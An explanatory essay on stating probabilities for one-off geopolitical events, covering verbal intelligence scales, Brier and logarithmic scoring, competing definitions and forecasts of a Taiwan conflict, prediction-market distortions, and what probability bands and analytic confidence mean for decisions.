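# Stating the probability of geopolitical events: rough bands, point estimates and false precision

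## Probabilities for one-off events and the scales used to state them

A geopolitical forecast is a judgement of how likely a political event is within a set period, such as a coup this year or a war before 2030. A forecaster asked about a war over Taiwan in the next twelve months can answer with a point estimate such as 4%, a band such as 2–8%, or a word such as "unlikely" (the figures are illustrative). Forecasting tournaments use numbers, while intelligence agencies mostly use words. Several agencies have an official verbal scale that assigns a numerical range to each phrase. Analysts have argued over whether to use numbers or words since at least the early 1950s, and they often cite the American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

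In early 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to assess a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plan to land a force of Cuban exiles who would overthrow Fidel Castro's government. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, recounts their reply, drawing on Peter Wyden's 1979 history of the affair. Among themselves the chiefs put the chance of success at about 30%, but their written report told Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said afterwards that he had expected readers to take the phrase as "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs that April and lost within days. In 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

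The original memorandum, from February 1961, complicates this story. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did write of "a fair chance of ultimate success", with no percentage attached. But they also called their view of the initial military landing "favorable", and they made ultimate success depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. They were assessing a landing near the town of Trinidad, and the CIA later moved it to the Bay of Pigs. So Kennedy had more to go on than one ambiguous adjective, and the 30% comes from a history published eighteen years after the event. Still, the chiefs had a view about the odds, and their wording let the president read a different one.

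### What the number means when the event happens once

A probability such as "30%" seems harder to interpret for a one-off event than for a coin toss. Anyone can toss a coin a thousand times and count the heads, but nobody can rerun the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, or next year in the Taiwan Strait, to count how often each outcome occurs.

The probability of a one-off event is usually understood as a degree of belief. Suppose a forecaster is offered a choice of two lottery tickets. One pays $100 if war breaks out over Taiwan this year. The other pays $100 if a blindfolded person draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 4 of them red. If she has no preference, her probability of war is 4%. If she prefers the war ticket, her probability is higher. On this reading, the number describes her state of knowledge, so a colleague with different information can hold 10% without either of them having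 made a mistake in logic.

So one outcome is also very weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. If the year passes peacefully, forecasts of 4% and 20% both look fine. A single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Testing forecasts requires many of them, on many different questions.

Some eminent thinkers have considered it pointless to state probabilities for one-off events. John Stuart Mill held that probability assessments "are of no real value" unless they rest on large volumes of reliable data. John Maynard Keynes, whose examples of true uncertainty included the prospect of a European war, wrote in 1937: "We simply do not know." Friedman and colleagues quote both, along with more recent doubters from the intelligence profession. Mark Lowenthal, in a standard textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction".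 Scholars of international relations add that politics is nonlinear, meaning that small causes can have huge effects, which ought to make fine distinctions between probabilities impossible. Experts also tend to be overconfident, and if an analyst's numbers are usually too extreme, stating them less precisely might make them more accurate.

Those who reply to Mill accept much of his objection. A forecaster's 4% is not a scientific measurement, and there is no long series of wars over Taiwan to derive it from. But a subjective judgement can still carry information, and we can check whether it does. Friedman and colleagues cite a study of Canadian intelligence reports whose forecasts matched events surprisingly well, and the "superforecasters", volunteers who predicted international events with considerable accuracy in large tournaments. I don't see how Mill's objection, as stated, can account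 for those records.

 They do less against Keynes, who was also thinking of prospects decades away, such as the rate of interest in twenty years' time.

### Calibration and the two scores

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of fifty different events over several years, about five should happen. If fifteen do, she has been understating the risk, even if her reasons seemed good each time.

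A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If 10 of 100 possible crises occur, forecaster A, who knows only the overall rate and gives each crisis a 10% chance, is perfectly calibrated. Forecaster B gives 40% to twenty of them, of which 8 occur, and 2.5% to the other eighty, of which 2 occur. B is equally well calibrated, but B's forecasts are far more useful because they show which crises are more likely.

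The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, separates the two. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 4% scores 0.04² = 0.0016 if there is no war and 0.96² = 0.9216 if there is one. Over the 100 crises, A averages 0.09 and B averages 0.0675. (Some tournaments add the squared gap for "yes" to the squared gap for "no", which doubles every figure.)

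A forecaster also gets the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability he believes. If he believes 30% and says 30%, he expects a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If he says 50% to be cautious, he expects 0.25. In general, stating *q* when he believes *p* adds (*q* − *p*)² to his expected score.

The logarithmic score has the same property. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. With natural logarithms, a 4% forecast earns ln 0.96 = −0.04 if peace holds and ln 0.04 = −3.22 if war comes. The two scores part company near the ends of the scale, as one can see by supposing that the unlikely event does happen:

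| Stated probability | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.922 | −3.22 |
| 1% | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | minus infinity |

If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance gets a Brier score only slightly worse than one who gave it 4%. Her logarithmic score is more than twice as bad, and anyone who called the event impossible gets an infinite penalty that no later forecasts can offset. The logarithmic score seems more appropriate for a war in which a company would lose its main factory.

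### Sherman Kent, the poets and the mathematicians

None of these methods works on a phrase like "a fair chance" until somebody attaches a number to it. Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, spent years trying to get his colleagues to do so. His 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, traces his concern to a March 1951 estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. The board had called an attack "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

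Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, with the rest scattered in between. They had all agreed to the sentence in the estimate, the twenty-ninth in the series, without agreeing on the odds it expressed.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but dropped that version because the evidence in intelligence work could not support such sharp distinctions. The second version started from the odds and had five steps. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. "Chances about even" meant 50%, give or take 10, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10. "Almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5.

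Kent left the word "possible" out of his table. He wrote that any of ten horses at the gate can possibly win, including one with three legs. He wanted analysts to use the word only when they could not estimate the odds at all, and never to add an adjective, as in "a serious possibility" or "a distinct possibility".

Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the table, and others fought it. Kent called his opponents "poets", which he did not mean as a compliment, and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general sense, and they liked being able to use phrases such as "may well" and "just possible". One of them accused Kent of giving language "a bogus precision". Their best argument was that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that such readers will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer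 has fixed it. Kent admitted that this was true and said he deplored it. By then he had long given up on an agreed vocabulary.

### The official scales today

Governments eventually adopted tables much like Kent's. The American one is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in its present form in January 2015. The table has seven ranges and two sets of terms for them, and analysts who express a likelihood must use one set or the other. Later amendments dealt with training and the office of the ombudsman and did not change the ranges. ODNI still listed the directive publicly in July 2026, and no revised scale from 2025 or 2026 has come to light.

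Britain's version, the Probability Yardstick, also has seven ranges and appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). NATO set out five ranges in the ratification draft of its doctrine on intelligence procedures. The final text, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016), is no longer active, and NATO restricts access to the 2021 and 2022 editions, so the five ranges are the latest public ones but may not be current.

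| ODNI | UK government | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Highly unlikely: below 10% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | |
| Unlikely / improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% | Even chance: 40–60% |
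| Likely / probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 60–90% |
| Very likely / highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | |
| Almost certain / nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% | Highly likely: above 90% |

On the NATO, American and British scales, the Joint Chiefs' 30% is "unlikely", which is much harder to mistake for encouragement than "a fair chance". The scales differ at other probabilities. An event at 15% is "unlikely" on NATO's scale and "very unlikely" on the American one. The British ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 8% has no exact term for it. A band of 2–8% for a Taiwan war fits inside NATO's lowest level, spans two American levels, and extends past Britain's "remote chance" into a gap.

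The American scale goes no lower than 1%, so an analyst who puts an event at one in a thousand has no official phrase for it. The lowest British and NATO ranges extend towards zero, but each uses the same words for 4% and 0.04%. For a firm that stands to lose $1 billion, those probabilities mean expected losses of $40 million and $400,000.

Both ODNI and the British government distinguish the probability of an event from analytic confidence, which is how good the grounds for that probability are. One can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, whereas an estimate of a 4% chance of war might rest on thin and conflicting reports. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. But in practice analysts sometimes leave out the likelihood. Friedman and colleagues note that the key judgments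 of the 2017 American assessment of Russian election interference used none of the fourteen probability terms in its own glossary. The agencies gave "high" or "moderate" confidence instead, which left readers to guess at the probability.

### How fine is too fine

The British government says it uses words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data and a figure like 55% would look overly precise. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst thinks even seven phrases are too many and proposes four. The analyst reports that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments he or she wrote and edited used the official scale, which is telling, though it is one person's recollection. The complaint that the scale makes analysts judge to within five percentage points is weaker, since "unlikely" and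 "likely" on the American list are each 25 points wide.

Friedman and colleagues treat each way of stating probability as a set of bins. An analyst who writes only "we judge that" sorts events into two bins, roughly likely and not. Three confidence levels make three bins, the American phrases make seven, and whole percentages from 0 to 100 make 101. Across 888,328 forecasts, they found that using coarser bins like these reduced accuracy.

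A finer probability scale helps only if the forecaster can tell its levels apart. If an analyst can distinguish events with a 2% chance from those with an 8% chance, calling both "highly unlikely" hides a fourfold difference in risk from the person who has to act on it. Writing 4% rather than 5% is false precision when the evidence doesn't support the distinction, and a reader may spend money because of it.

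## Defining a Taiwan conflict before estimating it

Two forecasters who give 1% and 30% for "a conflict over Taiwan" may disagree about China, or they may have different events in mind. In January 2024, one survey led to two accurate headlines that seem to conflict: The Hill's *Crisis in the Taiwan Strait likely in 2024, experts say* and Radio Free Asia's *China unlikely to invade Taiwan in next 5 years*. Lin, Hart and colleagues had surveyed 87 American and Taiwanese experts about several kinds of Chinese action for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Most thought a crisis was likely that year, and that it would most likely be a blockade or a looser "quarantine" of the island. They thought an invasion was unlikely even over five years.

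A newspaper can also describe a different event from the one a survey asked about. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that experts saw a "moderate" likelihood of a cross-strait war that year. But the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, had asked those experts about Chinese pressure that brings on "a severe cross-strait crisis", which can end without any fighting.

### Five events under one name

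Forecasting platforms have to define their events because someone must eventually decide the outcome of each question. Comparing their rules is a good way to see how much the meanings of "conflict" differ.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, in which several thousand analysts, specialists and members of the public forecast political events, put three kinds of conflict into one question. *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* (2023) defines an invasion as an attempt by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to land on, occupy or capture the main island of Taiwan. It defines a blockade as the use of ships or planes to stop people and goods from entering or leaving. Neither has to succeed to count. An attack means that Chinese weapons hit a civilian or military target on the main island, and cyberattacks do not count.

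Small changes in these rules can change which events count. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Chinese People's Liberation Army invade Taiwan by May 31, 2021?* (2020) defined invading as "initiating hostilities for the purpose of annexation". Under that wording, shelling Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island a few kilometres off the Chinese coast, might have counted as an invasion of Taiwan.

Blockades are harder to define, because China regularly holds military exercises around the island. Suppose the PLA closes the port of Kaohsiung for two days and calls it a drill. Under the rules of *China blockades Taiwan in 2025?*, on the play-money market Manifold, such a drill counted if one of several named news agencies or defence ministries confirmed a blockade. On Polymarket, where people bet real money in cryptocurrency, drills did not count, according to Benzinga's *Crypto Bettors Are Not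 Convinced Even As Beijing Conducts Military Drills* (2025). A later Polymarket contract, *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?*, requires China to stop normal foreign commercial traffic at Taiwan's main ports or airports for at least 24 hours, by force or the threat of it.

China could also take one of the smaller islands that Taiwan governs and leave the main island alone. At CSIS's *Report Launch* for a series of blockade wargames, the speakers treated this as a separate option for China's leader, Xi Jinping, alongside invasion and blockade. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Chinese security or paramilitary forces take possession of any island* (2022) counted a seizure only if China held an island for 24 consecutive hours. The islands included Penghu, Kinmen, Matsu and those Taiwan controls in the South China Sea. The crowd's last forecast was 1%, and China did not seize an island.

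The lowest threshold is an exchange of fire. Polymarket's *China x Taiwan military clash before 2027?* counts gunfire between the two militaries, but not warning shots. *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2025), on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, requires at least two deaths among the two sides' forces, including militia and police. A firefight that wounds one sailor would therefore count on Polymarket but not on Good Judgment Open. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* includes a still broader prediction, made in 2022 by the American scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro, of a "100% chance of some sort of use of force" within five years. Someone could accept that forecast and still put the probability of an invasion at 1%.

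A Chinese landing on Pratas, a remote atoll in the South China Sea that Taiwan garrisons, would expose most of these differences. It would count as the seizure of an island if the troops stayed a full day, but not as an attack on the main island. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic* (2026) requires only that Taiwan publicly accuse China of an unauthorised landing there. Polymarket's main invasion contract, whose rules appear in Struct's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?*, is the hardest to apply. It pays out if China begins an offensive to take control of any part of Taiwan's territory except uninhabited islands. Pratas has a garrison but no permanent civilian population, so bettors could dispute whether it counts as inhabited.

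The expected consequences also depend on the type of conflict. The experts in the 2024 CSIS survey were confident that the United States would intervene against an invasion or a blockade, but less confident that it would intervene against a quarantine. In its study of what a conflict would cost China, the German Marshall Fund (2026) classes a quarantine lasting several weeks as a "minor conflict" and analyses it separately from a major war.

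### Current estimates

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) reports a crowd forecast of 1% for its combined event. The initiative has closed and left only an archive, so nobody will update that figure. Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) has longer-range forecasts from volunteers, and Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* has a play-money price. The Sharp Take's *Will China Invade Taiwan?* (2026), an article on a betting-news site, lists Polymarket's invasion prices for several deadlines.

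Two expert surveys date from December 2025. *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025) reports how CFR's respondents rated the likelihood and impact of possible conflicts in the coming year. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* includes CFR's wording for the Taiwan scenario, "a 50 percent chance or higher". For *Surveying the Experts*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) asked 79 former US officials and China specialists how the risk of war had changed. The most recent view comes from US officials interviewed by Reuters for *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan as unlikely before 2028* (The Straits Times, 2026).

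The table runs roughly from the mildest event to the most severe.

| Date of estimate | Event | Horizon | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2025 | Severe crisis between China and Taiwan | During 2026 | 50% or higher | CFR, in Improve the News |
| Mar 2026 | Taiwan accuses China of landing personnel on Pratas | Before 1 Jan 2027 | 23% | Good Judgment Open |
| Jan 2026 | Clash that kills two or more members of the two sides' forces | Before 1 Oct 2026 | 16% | Good Judgment Open |
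| Jun 2026 | Blockade of all or part of the main island for 24 hours | By 31 Dec 2026 | 7% | Polymarket |
| 1 Dec 2025 | Invasion or blockade of, or attack on, the main island | To 1 Jun 2026 | 1% | RAND Forecasting Initiative |
| Late Apr 2026 | Offensive to control any inhabited Taiwanese territory | By end-2026; by end-2027 | 8%; 12% | Polymarket prices, in The Sharp Take |
| Jul 2025 | Full-scale invasion | Before 2028; 2030; 2035 | 20%; 30%; 41% | Metaculus |
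| May 2026 | Full-scale invasion | Before 2030 | 32% | Manifold |
| 1 Oct 2026 | Invasion | Before 2028 | "Unlikely" | US officials, in The Straits Times |
| Dec 2025 | US–China military conflict over Taiwan | Next three years | 41% of experts see a higher risk than a year earlier | Lin and colleagues |

Much of the spread comes from estimating different events. A crisis can be more likely than not while an invasion remains unlikely. The 16% for a deadly clash and the 1% for the main island are also compatible, because two coastguards could die in a confrontation near Kinmen without any shells landing on the main island.

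The 41% in the CSIS survey is the share of experts who think the risk has risen, not a probability of war. It would include someone who had moved from 1% to 2% as well as someone who had moved from 20% to 30%. Another 24% thought the risk had fallen, and 35% saw no change. Manifold's 32% adds little information to Metaculus's 30%, because Manifold will settle its market according to Metaculus's decision and its traders can read the Metaculus forecast before they bet.

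Differing definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Benzinga reported that on 30 December 2025 Polymarket traders put the chance of a blockade by June 2026 at 10%, down from 17% a month before. RAND's crowd had given 1% for almost the same months to a wider event, which also included an invasion or a missile strike. A wider event cannot be less likely than one of its parts, so RAND's figure should have been at least as high as the traders'. No blockade came, which is weak evidence for RAND's crowd. The crowd had given a 99% chance that no such event would happen, and the traders had given a 90% chance of no blockade, so the outcome shifts the odds in the crowd's favour by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1.

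### Converting between horizons

The estimates also cover periods from six months to almost ten years. To compare them, suppose that the chance of the event in any year, if it has not happened before, is always *p*. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

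A constant 2% chance each year adds up to 9.6% over five years (1 − 0.98⁵) and 18.3% over ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Multiplying 2% by the number of years gives 10% and 20%, which is close enough for most purposes. The shortcut fails at higher rates. An event with a 10% chance each year has a 65% chance of happening within ten years, but multiplying gives 100%.

Reversing the formula converts a probability *P* over *n* years into a constant yearly rate of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). In 2021 the British website UnHerd reported six superforecasters' estimates of the probability of a conflict between China and Taiwan that would kill at least 100 people within five years. The estimates ran from 8% to 23%, with a median of 14%. That range is equivalent to 1.7% to 5.1% a year, and the median to 3.0%. RAND's 1% for six months is about 2% a year. The 14% and 1% estimates are therefore close when converted to the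 same length of time, though they are for different events.

Two deadlines for the same event let a forecaster calculate the risk in between. In late April 2026, Polymarket's prices implied an 8% chance of an invasion by the end of 2026 and a 12% chance by the end of 2027. The 12% includes the 8%, which leaves a 4% chance that the invasion starts in 2027. There is a 92% chance that China doesn't invade in 2026, and if it doesn't, the probability for 2027 becomes 0.04/0.92 = 4.3%. A firm that has to decide in April 2026 would therefore use 4% for an invasion in 2027, while one that can wait until New Year's Day 2027 would use 4.3% if China hasn't invaded by then.

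This calculation is fragile because it depends on a small difference between two uncertain figures. If the price for end-2027 should have been 10% instead of 12%, the answer would fall by half, to 2.2%. The other deadlines in The Sharp Take's list also give reason for caution. Traders put the chance of an invasion at 2% by the end of June, 7% by the end of September and 8% by the end of the year. Taken literally, those prices imply a risk of 5.1% for July to September and then 1.1% for October to December. It is hard to see why Beijing would be nearly five times as likely to invade in the summer quarter, which is also typhoon season, so careless pricing seems a better explanation.

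A forecast with a fixed deadline should also fall as the deadline approaches, even without news. Benzinga reported Polymarket's price for an invasion by the end of 2026 as 12% at the end of December 2025. If the monthly risk had stayed constant, the price four months later would have been 8.2%, and it was about 8%. The shorter time left accounts for the drop, so it isn't evidence that tension eased. By early December 2026, with less than four weeks of the year left, the same calculation reduces both the 8% for an invasion and June's 7% for a blockade to about 1%. These 1% figures are projections, so a reader who needs the current price can take it from the market's own page and note the date.

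RAND avoided this effect by repeatedly asking its question with a new six-month window, so a change in its forecast was more likely to mean that people had changed their minds.

### When the yearly risk is not constant

Forecasters know a good deal about what could affect the timing of a Taiwan conflict, so they have less reason to assume a constant rate than if they knew nothing. Yang, writing for CNN, quotes the 2026 US threat assessment on what Beijing will weigh before using force: the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's politics, and whether the United States would intervene. All three can change from year to year.

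The officials who spoke to Reuters gave two main reasons for thinking an invasion before 2028 unlikely. One is that an anti-corruption campaign has delayed the PLA's preparations. Investigations and expulsions have left two active members, including Xi, on a military commission that used to have seven. The other is that Beijing wants to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election, which some Chinese officials hope will bring in a friendlier government. If the Democratic Progressive Party, which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term in a row, Reuters's sources think China may turn more towards force, and one said that 2028 would then become "pretty sporty".

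So the risk may be low in 2027 and higher afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly probabilities from 2027 to 2031 are 0.5%, 4%, 3%, 1.5% and 1%. The five-year probability is then 9.6%, the same as a constant 2% a year gives. But a company whose lease in Taiwan ends in December 2027 faces a quarter of the risk that the constant rate suggests, and one that opens a plant in January 2028 and leaves two years later faces 6.9% instead of 4.0%. The election result should also raise or lower the later figures substantially, and a forecaster can say in advance how each result would change them.

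The Metaculus figures already imply an annual rate that changes over time. The same page gave 5% for an invasion before 2026 and 20% for one before 2028, which implies 8.2% a year for 2026 and 2027. The rate then falls to 6.5% a year for 2028 and 2029, and to 3.4% a year for the next five years. In July 2025, then, these forecasters saw 2026 and 2027 as the most dangerous years, whereas the officials who spoke to Reuters in October 2026 saw the danger beginning in 2028. The Metaculus figures predate the later purges, so they are a poor guide to 2027.

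Experts still disagree about how much the purges matter. In the CSIS survey of December 2025, only 13% of the experts thought the purges had damaged readiness enough to stop China from using significant military force within two years, while about 57% thought the impact was major but would not stop it. Amanda Hsiao said in a March 2026 statement, quoted by Improve the News, that the leadership had "effectively set aside the option of an invasion" for at least two years. These views could both be right, because "significant military force" includes a blockade or a missile strike, which the PLA could carry out well before it was ready for a landing.

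### Why a market price is not quite a probability

A "yes" share in a prediction market typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "no" share does the reverse. If "yes" costs 8 cents, traders seem to put the probability at 8%. This is usually a fair reading for likely events in the near future, but for unlikely events that are a long way off, the price can differ from what traders believe for several reasons.

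The largest distortion in a prediction market price is often the cost of tying up money. At the price of 12 cents for an invasion by the end of 2027, a trader in April 2026 who thinks the probability is 6% can buy "no" at 88 cents and expect it to be worth 94 cents. That is a gain of 6.8% over twenty months, or about 4% a year. If a savings account also pays 4%, she has no reason to make the trade, and the price stays at twice her estimate. With the same interest rate and wait, an event that everybody considers impossible could trade at about 6 cents. An exchange can reduce this effect by paying interest on the money it holds.

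The same effect makes the 4.3% for 2027 unreliable. If the people buying "no" want 4% a year for waiting, almost all the difference between the two deadlines is payment for the extra year, and the estimate for 2027 falls to about 0.5%. The true probability could be anywhere between 0.5% and 4.3%, or outside that range if the prices are wrong for other reasons. Interest explains much less of the gap between Polymarket and RAND on a blockade, because adjusting for six months of interest lowers the traders' 10% only to about 8%.

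Fees have a similar but smaller effect. If a trade costs one cent a share, a trader who thinks a 3-cent share is worth 2 cents gains nothing by selling it, so the price can stay 50% above her estimate. In April 2026, Struct listed fees of $0 for the end-2026 invasion contract, so fees probably don't explain the contract's price.

The amount of money behind a price matters too. Struct put the total volume of the same contract at $25.4 million, from about 34,000 traders, but volume counts the same dollars each time they change hands. Less than $1 million was available for trading at that moment. Polymarket's blockade contract had a total volume of only $22,619 in June 2026. One determined bettor could move the price in a market that small, and so could a nervous exporter willing to overpay for a share as insurance.

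Payouts also depend on how somebody applies the contract's exact wording, so traders have to bet on that too. Suppose the chance of an invasion is 3%, and that if there is none, there is still a 2% chance that a disputed incident leads to a "yes" ruling. A "yes" share is then worth 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02, or 4.9 cents. For an event at 50%, the same 2% would add only one percentage point. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* (2026) reproduces the end-2027 contract's rule for what counts as confirmation. Official confirmation can come from China, Taiwan, the United Nations or any permanent member of its Security Council, and a consensus of credible reporting is also enough. China and the United States might well give opposite accounts of an unclear incident.

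Writers who follow these markets can get the rules wrong. The Sharp Take said that the invasion contract typically pays out on a landing or a declared blockade. The rule that Struct reproduces mentions only an offensive intended to establish control over territory, not a blockade. A shipping company that bought the contract to protect itself against a blockade could lose the money it spent on the contract as well as its cargo.

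### A checklist for the question

A forecaster can avoid most of these confusions by settling five things before choosing a number, a band or a word.

1. Event. Is it an invasion, a blockade, a strike, the seizure of an island or an exchange of fire? If several of them count, the question should list them.
2. Place. Does it cover the main island only, or also Penghu, Kinmen, Matsu and Pratas? A question about Taiwan's waters or airspace needs a distance from the coast.
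3. Threshold of force. How many deaths, or how many hours of closed ports, are enough? The wording should also deal with drills, warning shots, cyberattacks and drones. Good Judgment Open, in a question about the waters within 12 nautical miles of the main island, counted military drones but not balloons.
4. Horizon. On what dates does the period start and end? "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it is over.
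5. Who decides. Which governments or news organisations have to confirm the event, and what happens if they disagree?

A question that meets all five might read: "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will Chinese forces land on the main island of Taiwan, hit a target there with a weapon, or stop commercial traffic at one of its main ports for 24 hours, even during an exercise, according to both Reuters and the Associated Press?"

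## What a band can mean and how it can be scored

Forecasters use bands to report at least five different things, and a reader who mistakes one for another can make the wrong decision. Suppose that early in 2027 a firm that makes electronics in Taiwan asks a forecaster how likely a conflict over the island is in 2028, and she answers "2–8%". The firm can move its production elsewhere for $50 million, or stay and lose $1 billion if a conflict stops its exports. If it cares only about the average cost, it should move when the probability is above 5%, because 5% of $1 billion is $50 million. (These figures are illustrative.) The band includes probabilities above and below 5%, so the firm needs to know what she meant by it.

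### Five meanings of "2–8%"

The simplest possibility is that she believes 4% and gave a band because 4% sounded too exact. In that case, the firm should ask her for the number. At 4%, staying has an expected loss of $40 million, so the firm should stay.

She may instead be describing how far new evidence could move her estimate. Suppose China's armed forces will hold landing exercises in the summer of 2027. She sees one chance in three that they will raise her estimate to 8%, and two chances in three that they will lower it to 2%. Her estimate today must be 4%, the weighted average of the two. If the firm decides now, it stays, with an expected loss of $40 million. If it waits, it will move in the autumn for $50 million if her estimate rises, or stay with an expected loss of $20 million if it falls. The weighted average of those is $30 million, so waiting is worth $10 million, as long as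 moving costs no more in the autumn.

The band could also be the spread among several forecasters. If five people give 2%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 8%, their mean is 4% and their median 3%. Before using either, the firm should ask the person who said 8% for her reasons, since she may know something the others don't. Even a narrow spread can mislead, because five people who read the same reports can all be wrong in the same direction.

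The forecaster may instead have had two events in mind, giving 2% for an invasion and 8% for any invasion, strike or blockade. Averaging these to 5% would be a mistake, because 5% is not her probability for either event. A firm that cannot export during a blockade should use the 8% and move.

Finally, she may have no single number in mind, even privately. Her belief is then the whole set of probabilities from 2% to 8%, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. Staying is better at some of these probabilities and moving is better at others, so the firm needs a further rule to decide. One such rule is to act on the worst probability in the set, which would make the firm move.

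A choice between two lottery tickets can show whether a forecaster's belief is rounded or imprecise. One ticket pays $100 if a conflict occurs, and the other pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. A forecaster who believes the probability of conflict is 4% prefers the conflict ticket when the urn has three red balls and the urn ticket when it has five. Someone with an imprecise probability of 2–8% has no preference in either case, even if one of the prizes is raised to $101. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses this to distinguish being undecided from being indifferent, since an indifferent person would take the ticket with the extra dollar.

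### Why confidence is separate from probability

Analytic confidence concerns the grounds for a probability, and it needs a separate statement because equal probabilities can rest on different amounts of evidence. In a standard example, one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and another, which may be biased either way, has never been tossed. It seems reasonable to give each coin a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. If both then land heads, and the observer began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, her probability of another head rises to 67% for the untested coin but only to 50.5% for the tested one.

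Two probabilities can also differ when the grounds for them are equally good. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a shuffled deck of cards. The chance of drawing a black card is one in two and the chance of drawing an ace is one in thirteen, but there is equal reason to trust both figures.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the official American definitions of confidence combine too many things, including the number of sources, gaps in knowledge and the risk of deception. They also doubt that all of these matter in themselves, since one decisive source can be enough. They propose telling the decision maker three things: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people could disagree about the probability, and how much the estimate is likely to change with further work.

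In standard decision theory, the reliability of the evidence doesn't directly affect the choice, so a 4% chance counts the same whether it comes from a long record or a hunch. But reliability does affect whether a leader can justify the choice to others. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but gave the judgement "low confidence" because he could not find the programme's other parts. By Hayden's account, Bush replied that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and decided not to strike.

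When analysts disagree about a probability, the disagreement is useful mainly because it prompts questions about their reasons, which an average would leave out. During the search for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA team put the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. President Barack Obama asked why they differed. Morell explained that the team had had recent successes, whereas he had seen analysts misjudge Iraq's weapons using the same kind of circumstantial evidence.

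When to act depends partly on whether waiting is likely to bring more information. In autumn 2010 Obama asked for more intelligence on the compound. By the following spring the evidence was still inconclusive, but the agencies had run out of ways to get more, and each week of delay gave the occupants another chance to leave.

These three aspects of confidence can conflict. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a war between the United States and China by 2030. Any estimate of its probability relies heavily on speculation, and reasonable people can disagree widely about it, but further study is unlikely to change anyone's view in time to matter. A firm that hears only "low confidence" might commission another report when it would do better to decide.

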